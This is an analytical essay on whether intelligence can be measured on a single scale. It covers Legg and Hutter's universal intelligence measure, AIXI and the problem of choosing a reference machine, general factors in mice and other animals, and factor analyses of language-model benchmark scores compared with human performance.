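An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has about one in a million. The weights have to be unequal because equal positive weights for infinitely many environments would add up to an infinite total.

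Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four terms and then 58. If simple patterns count for more, agents that expect them will do better on average. Legg and Hutter accept that such an agent can be unlucky. They imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, handing over the note whenever the answer is yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will say yes without hesitation, even if the man secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A dim player who says no would survive only by luck.

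Legg and Hutter weighted each environment by its complexity, and they thought this kept human bias out of the score. The designers of an IQ test choose how many verbal questions and visual puzzles to include, and their culture and theories affect that choice. Every general model of computation proposed so far has turned out to have the same power, so Legg and Hutter regarded computation as a fundamental notion that isn't specific to any culture or species.

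The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. A program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward will score higher than one that acts at random, and one that remembers two steps back will generally score higher than one that remembers a single step. All of these except the random program would outscore Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which could play only chess. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), to Deep Blue's score. Legg and Hutter suggest that a person might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

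*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to this emphasis on simplicity. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those of 100 bits or fewer. A nurse's skill on a night ward would hardly count, because no short program could describe the ward, its patients and their families. A mind that can manage a ward can probably manage many simple environments too, but nearly all of its score would come from the simple ones, which is strange for a measure of general ability.

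### AIXI, the highest scorer

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, an ideal reward-maximising agent that Hutter had described some years earlier. It begins by giving every environment a probability, higher for simpler ones. After each observation, it raises the probability of environments that made the observation likely and lowers the probability of those that made it unlikely. It then works out the expected future reward of every possible way of acting, across all the environments, and takes the first step of the best one.

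AIXI gets the highest Υ score partly because of how Υ is defined. Υ is the expected reward that AIXI maximises, and Legg and Hutter derived it from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations. They also cite a more independent result, that AIXI converges to the best possible performance in every environment where a general agent could do so. No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

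A high score would not show that an agent has a single underlying capacity. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that if rewards in the distant future count for little, an agent could get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by following a long enough table of AIXI's first moves. Legg and Hutter accept such cases because they care only about how well an agent performs, not how it does so. By their definition, a table of answers would be as intelligent as anything else with the same score. The definition is coherent, and it supports the claim that intelligence can be measured, but not the claim that it is one capacity.

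### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Defining K requires choosing a reference machine, in effect a programming language, and the choice affects the weights. Suppose there are only three environments, with programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, or 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 after rescaling to add up to 1. On another machine the lengths might be 3, 2 and 1 bits, which would reverse the weights.

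| | First environment | Second | Third | Score with weights 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | Score with weights 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

A's first score is 4/7 × 0.9 + 2/7 × 0.2 + 1/7 × 0.2 = 0.60. A is more intelligent than the other agent on the first machine and much less intelligent on the second, although neither agent has changed. A scores higher whenever the first environment has more than 6/11 of the total weight.

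Changing the machine alters the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. Computer scientists often treat the choice of machine as harmless for this reason, since a few hundred bits hardly matter for a string of a trillion digits. But each bit doubles or halves an environment's weight, so ten bits can change its importance about a thousandfold. In the example, no program's length changed by more than two bits.

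Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that a different reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference machine was simple. In 2015, Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be. In one environment, pressing the left button first brings the maximum reward for ever, and any other first move brings nothing for ever. On some reference machine, the program for this environment is so short that the environment gets 99.9% of the weight. Every agent that presses left first then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001. AIXI, built for an ordinary machine, would rank among the least intelligent agents on this measure if it happened to press right first.

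AIXI can also fail an ordinary test if its own reference machine is a bad one. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" version that starts with a strong belief that any departure from a certain routine will lead to zero reward forever. As long as the routine brings a little reward, this AIXI never tests the belief, so it never finds out that the belief is false. The routine can be almost anything a computer could follow. For any such routine, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which the routine gets close to the highest possible intelligence score.

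These reference machines are bizarre, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One attempt was to rank machines by how easily other machines could simulate them, but the resulting probabilities do not settle down to a stable ranking. Another proposal is to allow only machines that can imitate a chosen standard machine, and be imitated by it, with few extra bits. The standard machine still has to be chosen, and the rule may not exclude dogmatic machines. A dogmatic machine needs only about ten extra bits to imitate an ordinary one, even if its AIXI will abandon the routine only when its expected reward falls below a thousandth of the maximum. The number of extra bits an ordinary machine needs to imitate the dogmatic one depends mainly on how complex the routine is, and doing nothing is a very simple routine.

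A test designer can reduce, but not remove, the dependence on the choice of machine. Legg and Hutter describe the C-Test, in which people or programs continue sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m) and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (the answer is g). On a formal measure of complexity, the first scores 9 and the second 12. Each question has one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives, so it will stay the simplest under most changes of machine. But the C-Test covers only pattern-finding. Legg and Hutter think a better test would require the agent to act, because success in the world takes more than insightful observation.

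### No free lunch

We can't avoid choosing weights by counting every problem equally. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, all search methods do equally well on average across all possible problems if each problem counts equally.

A small case of prediction works the same way. Eight sequences of three digits can be made from 0s and 1s. One program sees the first two digits and predicts that the third will repeat the second. Another predicts that it will differ. If all eight sequences count equally, each program is right about four of them. So is every other program, because each opening pair is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another. If 000 and 111 instead count three times as much as the others, because they are the simplest, the first program scores 8 out of 12 and the second scores 4.

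Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their definition because their weights are unequal, so some agents can do better than others across the whole range. They accept that a broader theorem might one day limit what computable agents can score, in which case their definition might be too broad, but they knew of no such theorem.

The theorem does show that no agent would be intelligent in every possible world. A world where all sequences were equally likely would have no patterns to learn, so past experience would be useless. Anyone who uses the theorem to argue against general intelligence needs to explain why such worlds should count as much as worlds with seasons and gravity. Yudkowsky adds that preferences need some order too, because an agent with completely disordered preferences could not optimise even an orderly world.

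Goldfeder and colleagues nevertheless use the theorem to argue that true generality is impossible, and they reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible. They also argue that an agent that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This separate argument is convincing only if the tasks have little in common. Learning to read, for example, helps with law, cookery and chemistry. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, though it can also hurt when the tasks compete for capacity.

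They also judge the definition as a target for agents to reach, when it is a scale for comparing them. Legg and Hutter's formula does not require any agent to do well everywhere. An agent can have a modest score, and one agent can outscore another, even if nobody could ever build the agent with the highest score.

### Is human intelligence general?

LeCun, Goldfeder and their colleagues also disagree with Hassabis about which problems count. According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), LeCun's main argument is that we seem general to ourselves because we notice only the problems we can think of, and so don't count our failures at the many we can't.

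Goldfeder and colleagues support this by pointing to the number of possible problems, where a problem can be any rule that turns inputs into outputs. With just ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 2^1024 different rules for giving a yes-or-no answer, or about 10^308. But nearly all of those rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody could learn except by memorising them. If we treat our failure to learn them as a serious limitation, we are again counting all problems equally, which makes every learner look equally bad.

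Chess is a better example for their side, because it has structure that machines exploit far better than we do. According to The Decoder, LeCun explains that people lack the memory to search through many lines of play at once. Echolocation is another good example, since bats are much better at it than people. Both weaken LeCun's claim that people are general across all the problems they can imagine, because we can imagine chess and are still poor at it. They show that human ability is uneven on problems that have learnable solutions.

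Hassabis replied that it is amazing that people could invent chess at all, or science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is good evidence of breadth, because human brains did not evolve to design aircraft. It is weaker evidence of generality across all problems, because people invented chess to suit human players, and a game that required remembering millions of positions would not have caught on.

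Hassabis also argued, on more theoretical grounds, that a brain with unlimited resources could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt the premise that brains are approximately Turing machines (idealised general-purpose computers). The argument also doesn't help to rank minds, because an old laptop with unlimited time and memory could run any program too, including any learning program. If Hassabis and the laptop are both general in this sense, generality cannot explain why one is more intelligent than the other.

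Goldfeder and colleagues also accuse their opponents of circular reasoning, because people first define generality by what humans can do and then offer humans as the model of it. That criticism is fair to some popular definitions of artificial general intelligence, but not to Hassabis's theoretical argument, which defines generality by what is computable. Both sides could agree that humans are very general compared with a chess program and very narrow compared with the space of all computable problems, but they would still need to decide which comparison matters.

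### Weights without an arbitrary choice

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that any such decision would be somewhat arbitrary. They define general intelligence as covering many goals in many environments, but people cope with only a few of the possible environments. Nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea, inside the Earth's crust or at the centre of a star. If we mark down a self-driving car because it plays chess poorly, a dolphin could mark us down because we can't communicate by echolocation. We could give more weight to the goals and environments that humans favour, but the score would then only measure similarity to us. If we try to be impartial instead, we again get rival scales that disagree and are about equally plausible.

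Before anyone can choose weights, somebody has to decide what counts as one task, and that decision can change which agent scores higher. With equal weights, agent B beats agent A by 0.67 to 0.43. If a test designer splits the first environment into four variants, and each agent does as well in every variant as it did in the original, there are six equally weighted environments and A wins by 0.67 to 0.53. Chess could similarly count as one task or as three (openings, middle games and endgames). Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of vision. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, and leaving it out would ignore a large part of human cognition, but there is no obvious rule for how much it should count relative to verbal puzzles.

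They concede that a real general capacity behind performance in many domains would partly solve the problem, but they doubt that one exists, relying on Howard Gardner's claim that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in humans. This is the weakest part of their case. The positive manifold is robust, and most of Gardner's intelligences fit it. If skills correlate well, the choice of weights has little effect on the ranking, just as two broad batteries of tests put people in nearly the same order. The argument from weights is much stronger for agents whose strengths do not correlate, as with Carlsen and the ant.

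One reply is that we can base the weights on the world we live in. Statisticians who measure inflation face a similar problem, since the price of bread may rise while the price of televisions falls. They weight each price by how much households spend on the item, which is hardly arbitrary. We could likewise weight each environment by how often agents meet it. This deals well with Leike and Hutter's strangest cases. In our world, the first button an agent presses very rarely decides everything that happens to it afterwards, so we have good reason to reject a reference machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where it does.

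But a single world contains many sets of weights. Inflation for a pensioner differs from inflation for a student because they buy different things. Similarly, a desert ant's environments are mostly sand, while a nurse's are mostly wards, corridors and conversations. If each is scored with the weights of its own surroundings, their scores are on different scales. If both are scored with the nurse's weights, the ant will do badly for reasons that have little to do with how well it thinks.

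Frequency can also be a poor guide to importance. Cardiac arrests are rare on most wards, but a nurse who could handle everything else would not be a good nurse. Someone has to judge how much handling an arrest should count, because its frequency doesn't settle that. Goldfeder and colleagues face the same difficulty with their own proposal, which measures how quickly a system learns tasks that have utility. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible meanings of utility, but leave the choice open because they think it makes little difference to their argument. The choice could still greatly change the results. A system that learns quickly to trade shares but slowly to comfort the dying might rank above a system with the opposite strengths if utility meant economic value, and below it if the public voted on which tasks matter.

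So facts about the world can narrow down the weights, and for a particular purpose they may almost determine them. A hospital, for example, can work out fairly well which abilities it needs. But its ranking of candidates would apply only to hospital work, and an airline would be right to use a different one.

Another reply is to compare agents without weights. If one agent is at least as good as another in every environment and better in some, it will never score lower, whatever the weights are. An agent that scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 in the three environments would rank above both A and B whichever reference machine was used. This method gives a partial order, which ranks some pairs of agents but not others, such as A and B.

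The reply fails if it covers every environment that a computer could simulate. Leike and Hutter prove that, across that full range, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. Suppose that two agents behave identically for four steps, and that at the fifth one goes left and the other goes right. One environment leads them through those four steps, and from then on always rewards the agent that went left and never rewards the other. Another environment does the opposite, so each agent beats the other somewhere. The same holds for AIXI and an agent that acts at random. These environments are artificial but not complicated, so a limit on complexity would not exclude them all.

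To rank anyone in this way, we have to leave some environments out, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. This is a smaller decision than choosing an exact weight for every environment. Most people would drop an environment designed only to punish whoever turns right at the fifth step, and few would drop both chess and navigation. If people agreed on which environments to include, some rankings would not depend on how anyone weighted those environments.

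The number of pairs this method could rank depends on how strongly abilities are correlated. If two agents had an equal chance of being ahead in each environment, and the environments were independent, one of them would be ahead in all three a quarter of the time. With ten environments, this would happen about once in 512 pairs. It would happen far more often if agents that are good at one thing were usually good at others. This is usually true of people, so the method would leave fewer pairs unranked among people than among agents with unrelated strengths.

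## Do animals and AI systems differ along one dimension?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The more the abilities of animals or AI systems rise and fall together in the same way, the further we can rank them without agreeing on how much each ability should count. Researchers have looked for this pattern among mice, pigeons and apes, and more recently among language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

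### General factors in animals

*The causes of variation in learning and behavior* describes how Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks. The mice had to learn to fear a signal, hold back from an action with unpleasant results, tell smells apart, find their way around, and keep track of their own movements. Laboratory mice are often almost identical genetically, so the researchers chose a varied strain to have differences to study. Mice that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor explained 38% of the differences in their performance.

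Other studies have found much the same. According to *A Modular Mind?*, the general factors reported in mice account for 23% to 44% of the variance. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of a general factor in dogs, non-human primates and some birds. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) found evidence of one in pigeons, in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed the earlier research in *The evolution of general intelligence* and judged it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates.

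In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier (2020) reported an average of 0.185 across 555 correlations between animals' cognitive abilities (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). Poirier took this as relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

These two verdicts rest on fairly similar numbers. If five tasks all correlate at 0.185, their first principal component captures (1 + 4 × 0.185)/5, or about 35% of the variance, which is close to the 38% in Matzel's mice. Five unrelated tasks would still give 20%. The 38% is not directly comparable to the 40% that researchers often quote for humans, because human batteries usually contain more tests, and the first component's share falls as tests are added. Twelve tasks that correlate at 0.185 would give about 25%, whereas twelve human tests that correlate at 0.45 would give about 50%. At these correlations,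 a person's score on one test predicts about 20% of the variance in another (0.45 squared), and an animal's predicts about 3%.

A defender of the single-capacity view can reply that animal tests are noisy. A mouse may be frightened or not hungry, which lowers the correlations between tasks. Suppose that animals' scores on a task correlate at only 0.5 with their scores on the same task a week later. Spearman's correction would then raise the correlation of 0.185 to 0.37, which is much closer to the human figure. But the correction depends on an accurate estimate of the noise, so testing the same animals repeatedly would provide better evidence.

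It is also unclear what the factor measures. Burkart and colleagues distinguish a statistical factor from general intelligence in the broad sense, which involves reasoning and flexible behaviour. They proposed tests of whether the statistical factor reflects this broader intelligence, and found that rodent studies increasingly met their criteria but that researchers had hardly explored them in primates or birds. A mouse that does well on five tasks may simply be quick to form associations. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions a proposal that associative learning matters more in animals' test results and that humans are more likely to work out rules. If that is right, a mouse's general factor and a person's could be statistically similar but have little else in common.

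Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, replied to Burkart and colleagues that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and not a cognitive trait, so it explains nothing about how minds evolved. The same dispute exists over human g, and the animal data do not resolve it. But Flaim and Blaisdell point out that researchers can study the causes of the general factor in animals with experiments they could not run on people.

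### Ants, wasps and food-storing birds

A bird that hides seeds in autumn has to remember in winter where it put them. Burkart and colleagues use this as an example of a domain-specific ability, one that an animal can use only for the problem it evolved to solve. Natural selection can give a species an excellent memory for places without improving the rest of its mind. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, this might happen because winter comes every year and kills the birds that store food badly, so selection repeatedly favors the same ability. Innovation is unlikely to evolve this way, because it means dealing with new problems.

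Some specialised behaviour looks clever until something interrupts it. A digging wasp measures its hole before placing a larva and some prey inside. If anything disturbs the wasp partway through, it has to start the whole sequence again. The desert ant's way of finding home is a more impressive specialisation.

Someone who thinks intelligence is a single capacity could reply that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a path, in different ways. That gives us a task on which to compare them, but it does not show that they share a capacity. A calculator and an accountant can both add up columns of figures, but this does not mean that the calculator has some of the ability that makes the accountant good at her job. Better evidence would be that skill at the task correlates with skill at other tasks, or that the animal can use that skill elsewhere.

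There is some evidence of this kind for mice. Matzel's group tested mice on five tasks, one of which required them to keep track of their own movements, as the desert ant does. Mice that were good at this task tended to be good at the others. An ability can therefore be a separate specialisation in one species and part of a general pattern in another, so we can't conclude from the ant that navigation is unrelated to general intelligence, or from the mouse that the ant has general intelligence.

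It is also hard to tell from an adult animal's behaviour whether an ability is a specialisation. Burkart and colleagues distinguish abilities that develop automatically with fixed content from abilities that an animal learns and practises until they become automatic. Reading is an example of the second kind. It is fast, effortless and hard to switch off, but people have to learn it. Burkart and colleagues think the minds of humans and other vertebrates contain both kinds, in proportions that vary widely between species.

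Each general factor discussed so far describes differences among individuals of a single species. Ranking species requires different evidence, because mice could differ from one another in general learning ability even if mice and crows differed in many unrelated ways. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports positive correlations across species between innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and the ability to adjust when the rewarded choice changes, with few signs of trade-offs. This supports a rough ranking of some species on some abilities, although spatial memory seems to be an exception.

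It is hard to design a test that is fair to two species. A fish may fail a test that a monkey passes because the fish sees the signal poorly or does not want the food. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* reviews the psychologist Euan Macphail's claim that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence. It agrees with critics that the claim is hard to assess without a scale of intelligence, and recommends comparing species on specific abilities instead. The choice of abilities matters too. *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, summarises an argument that comparative psychologists overvalue human-like skills and wrongly assume that skills cluster in animals as they do in us.

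### Language models as test-takers

Language models are in some ways ideal subjects for this research. They can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, and there are hundreds of them. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public repository and cut them down to 591 by removing near-duplicates. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests of common-sense reasoning, arithmetic, reading and specialist knowledge. One question described a woman with a bucket whose dog is running around to avoid a bath, and asked what happens next. (She gets the dog wet, and it runs away again.)

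Every test correlated positively with every other, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. Both figures are higher than in humans. Ilić and Gignac suggest that this is partly because many of the tests were very long, which makes scores reliable. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also rather alike, since all used text and none measured spatial ability. Similarity probably doesn't fully explain the high correlations, because even the verbal parts of the Wechsler intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

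The models did not show the human pattern of abilities beneath g. Ilić and Gignac sorted their tests into four broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model and expected four matching factors, but that structure did not fit. They found one factor besides g, which combined reading with specialist knowledge. The three composite tests of specialist knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or more. A model trained on text about medicine has usually been trained on text about law too, whereas people who know medicine often know little law.

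Ilić and Gignac left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and skills. They found that larger models tended to score higher on the factor, which had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

Krakauer found an even stronger general factor in a much smaller sample of 19 models, where the first component explained 90% of the variance in scores on five benchmarks. He then divided the models by release date and used four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for seven released in the next six months, and 64% for four released after that. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers began to build models that reason at length before answering or use outside tools.

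The last step of that fall is very weak evidence. Four models can differ along at most three components, so the first would capture at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks had nothing in common, and usually much more. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a significance test. The earlier part of the fall is based on seven or eight models in each era, and he found no significant second factor in any of the tests he could run.

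Krakauer also reports trade-offs between abilities once the general factor is removed. The remaining correlations between the five benchmarks average −0.24, and he reads the negative ones as signs that models gain in one area at the expense of another. Most of this negative correlation results from how the general factor is removed. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its own general level on one benchmark must be below it on others. Five quantities that add up to zero and vary equally must have an average correlation of −1/4, close to the −0.24 he found. The correlations between individual pairs are more informative. Scores on competition mathematics and advanced science questions still correlate positively (0.59), as do scores on school arithmetic and writing code (0.53).

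### Why the scores rise together

Spearman's schoolboys were of roughly the same generation, but a sample of language models usually spans several years of rapid progress, and later models are better at nearly everything. If release date explains half the variance in each of two otherwise unrelated benchmarks, their scores will correlate at √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.5, about as strongly as human mental tests do. Release date explains between 47% and 72% of the variance in Krakauer's benchmarks.

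The usual way to correct for progress over time is to predict each model's score from its release date, then analyse how far the actual score falls above or below the prediction. When Krakauer did this, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. Progress over time therefore explains some of the general factor, but not all of it.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied the same remedy to a larger and more recent sample, a leaderboard from July 2026. Of its 421 model configurations (one model can appear several times, with different settings for how much it reasons), 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first component explained 79.4% of the total variance in those scores. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance shared by the benchmarks, and for 59.6% after Zhu adjusted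 for release date. The drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result, though it uses data from the same company as Zhu, so the two results are only partly independent.

| | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance on the first dimension | Share after adjusting for release date |
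|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | – |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | – |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 75% (of shared variance) | 60% (of shared variance) |

The number of dimensions researchers find depends partly on their rule for when to stop counting. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study that found three, for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning, and Zhu mentions one that found eight. Zhu therefore also hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid work, a model's average on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. Three factors did consistently better than the average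 under the methods that predicted best, but worse under another family of methods. A single number therefore captures most of the differences between these models, though it probably misses a little.

Krakauer points out two problems besides release date. Language models learn from much the same text, and developers know the benchmarks and work to improve their scores on them. Either could make scores rise together without any general ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers do unrelated work on each because customers want them all.

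In the contingent world, the common cause lies outside the models. Similarly, pupils at a wealthy school may be better than others at both Latin and rowing because the school pays for good teachers of both. A factor analysis of pupils from many schools would then find a general factor of Latin-and-rowing ability, caused by differences in the schools' budgets.

Epoch AI offers some evidence for the contingent world. In its data, the first component accounts for about half the variance, and a second is borderline significant. Models that score high on the second are good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest scorers were all older versions of Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software on its own, and this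 had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI considers this only a small piece of evidence, which seems right for a borderline component. The first component's share of the variance is also well below the other studies' figures, but Epoch AI used a wider range of benchmarks and had to estimate many missing scores.

In the deep world, training a model on chess problems should also make it better at diagnosing illnesses, while in the contingent world it shouldn't. Developers can test this by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether they practised chess, which nobody can do with children. Outsiders can only check whether scores on an unusual benchmark, one that no developer has prepared for, correlate with scores on the rest. Such a benchmark is hard to identify because, as Epoch AI notes, outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

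*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that a strong general factor would not show that any one model is general, because g describes differences across a population. If a hundred pocket calculators ran at different speeds, the fast ones would be faster at addition, division and square roots. A general factor would then explain almost all the variance in their performance, even though each calculator could do only arithmetic.

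### Comparing models with people

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* On the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, Astra scored about 21% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published that November.

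Astra's mathematics score is the share of problems that it solved, while its freelance score is the share of projects on which its work was at least as good as a human professional's. The scores therefore don't mean that Astra is between four and five times as good at mathematics as at freelance work. Each percentage also depends on which tasks the designers included. If the designers doubled the number of freelance projects by adding simple ones that Astra always completes, its score would rise from 21% to about 60% without Astra getting better at anything.

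Even on one test, equal steps in score may not be equal steps in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* gives the example of two people who score 6/10 and 4/10 in mathematics. Their scores don't mean that the first is 50% better at it. Ratings based on contests, like those in chess, have clearer units, because a given gap in rating corresponds to a given chance of winning. But those units measure only the chance of beating others. If my chance of outscoring you in mathematics rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, my rating has risen by the same amount each time, but this doesn't show how much mathematics I learned at each step.

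The Epoch Capabilities Index, an attempt at a common scale, combines dozens of benchmarks into one number for each AI model. Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert this number into an expected score on each benchmark. The number is abstract on its own, and the scale's equal intervals come from the statistical model's assumptions. The method also works only to the extent that a single dimension describes the test-takers' abilities.

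Astra's two scores are compatible with a single dimension, since one test may be much harder than the other. But if scores on every test rise with one underlying ability, every test must rank the test-takers in the same order, apart from chance. So if A clearly beats B on one test but loses clearly to B on another, at least two abilities are involved.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* suggests that such reversals are fairly uncommon among models. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings is 0.73, and nearly as high for benchmarks of different kinds (0.68) as for benchmarks of the same kind (0.79). Part of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart, which almost any benchmark will rank in the same order. Rankings of models released within the same few months are more likely to conflict.

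It is easy to find tests that rank people and AI models in opposite orders, and no single index can reproduce both orders. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) notes that most people get nearly everything right on some abstract visual puzzles that many models find hard. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, skilled non-specialists score 22%, slightly worse than guessing, while specialists score 81% and the best model scores 95%.

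The analysis therefore estimates four abilities, instead of one, for every model and every group of people. Its August 2026 estimates put the best models ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge and about level with skilled generalists in carrying out long tasks. The models had probably passed the average person, but not the experts, in abstract puzzles. FrontierMath mainly tests scientific knowledge and the Remote Labor Index mainly tests long tasks, so on this analysis Astra's two scores measure largely different abilities.

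The case for more than one dimension is much stronger than the case for these four in particular. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, because most models and people have taken few of the tests. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. Adding assumptions, including that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, made the abilities consistent across runs, but four runs out of ten still placed the human groups differently. The fourth ability is inferred mostly from old question-and-answer tests that nobody has given to the latest models.

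AI models resemble one another in their strengths and weaknesses much more than they resemble people. Someone who compares only models could reasonably think intelligence is close to one-dimensional, but would have to give up that idea after including people in the comparison.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A system is outwardly familiar if it succeeds and fails where we do, and inwardly familiar if it does so by similar processes. An octopus is stranger than a dog but still has to find food and a mate. AI systems have no such needs, run on different hardware and did not evolve, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect them to combine superhuman ability with mistakes that few people would make.

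Image classifiers, which label pictures, make mistakes of this kind. Researchers can get a classifier to mislabel an image by changing it in ways too subtle for people to notice, and critics have inferred from such failures that these systems never learned what the objects are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the 2019 explanation by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that classifiers respond consistently to features of the image that people can't see. People have blind spots too. In some optical illusions, two equal lines still look unequal after we measure them, but nobody takes this as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

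If a system reliably makes a bizarre error on something people find easy, it isn't at least as good as people at everything. But that one failure is little evidence against the weaker claim that the system can achieve many kinds of goal.

Human abilities tend to go together, so we are used to inferring a lot from a single error. A person who cannot count the letters in a short word, for example, is unlikely to be a good mathematician. But this inference relies on correlations among people, and a language model may be bad at counting letters and very good at mathematics. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same reasoning to success, arguing that a high score on an IQ test does not show that an AI system has the other abilities that usually go with high scores in people.

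They go too far, though, in saying that nobody should generalise from a test of one capacity to an AI system's overall capacities. A model's score on one benchmark predicts its scores on others quite well. A new model that does well on science questions will probably do well on coding too, because earlier models did. That inference is sound as long as it relies on evidence about models, but it gets weaker for tasks that differ greatly from the benchmarks. For example, in *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, were not necessarily the ones whose answers people preferred.

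Some errors reveal a gap in a model's abilities and also cast doubt on its earlier successes. If a model solves a logic puzzle about three dinner guests but fails when the guests are called passengers, the failure suggests that it had not worked out the first answer. An isolated mistake on an unrelated task does not cast doubt on that answer.

The pattern of errors also matters. Dhar and colleagues compare systems with the same average score. One might solve every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it, while another succeeds and fails at all levels. They consider the first more general and more predictable, and think researchers can measure generality this way without assuming that a single inner capacity explains it. However, it is hard to decide which tasks are difficult for a strange intelligence. If people set the difficulty levels, a model's failures will look scattered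 even if they follow a regular pattern specific to that model.

### Has AI reached general intelligence?

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued that it does. They argued that general intelligence does not require perfection or competence at everything, since no human has either. Critics disputed the conclusion in the same journal. The AI researcher François Chollet had raised a well-known objection to arguments of this kind in 2019. According to Krakauer, he argued that benchmarks measure skill, and that a developer can produce skill with enough training data without giving the system any general ability to reason.

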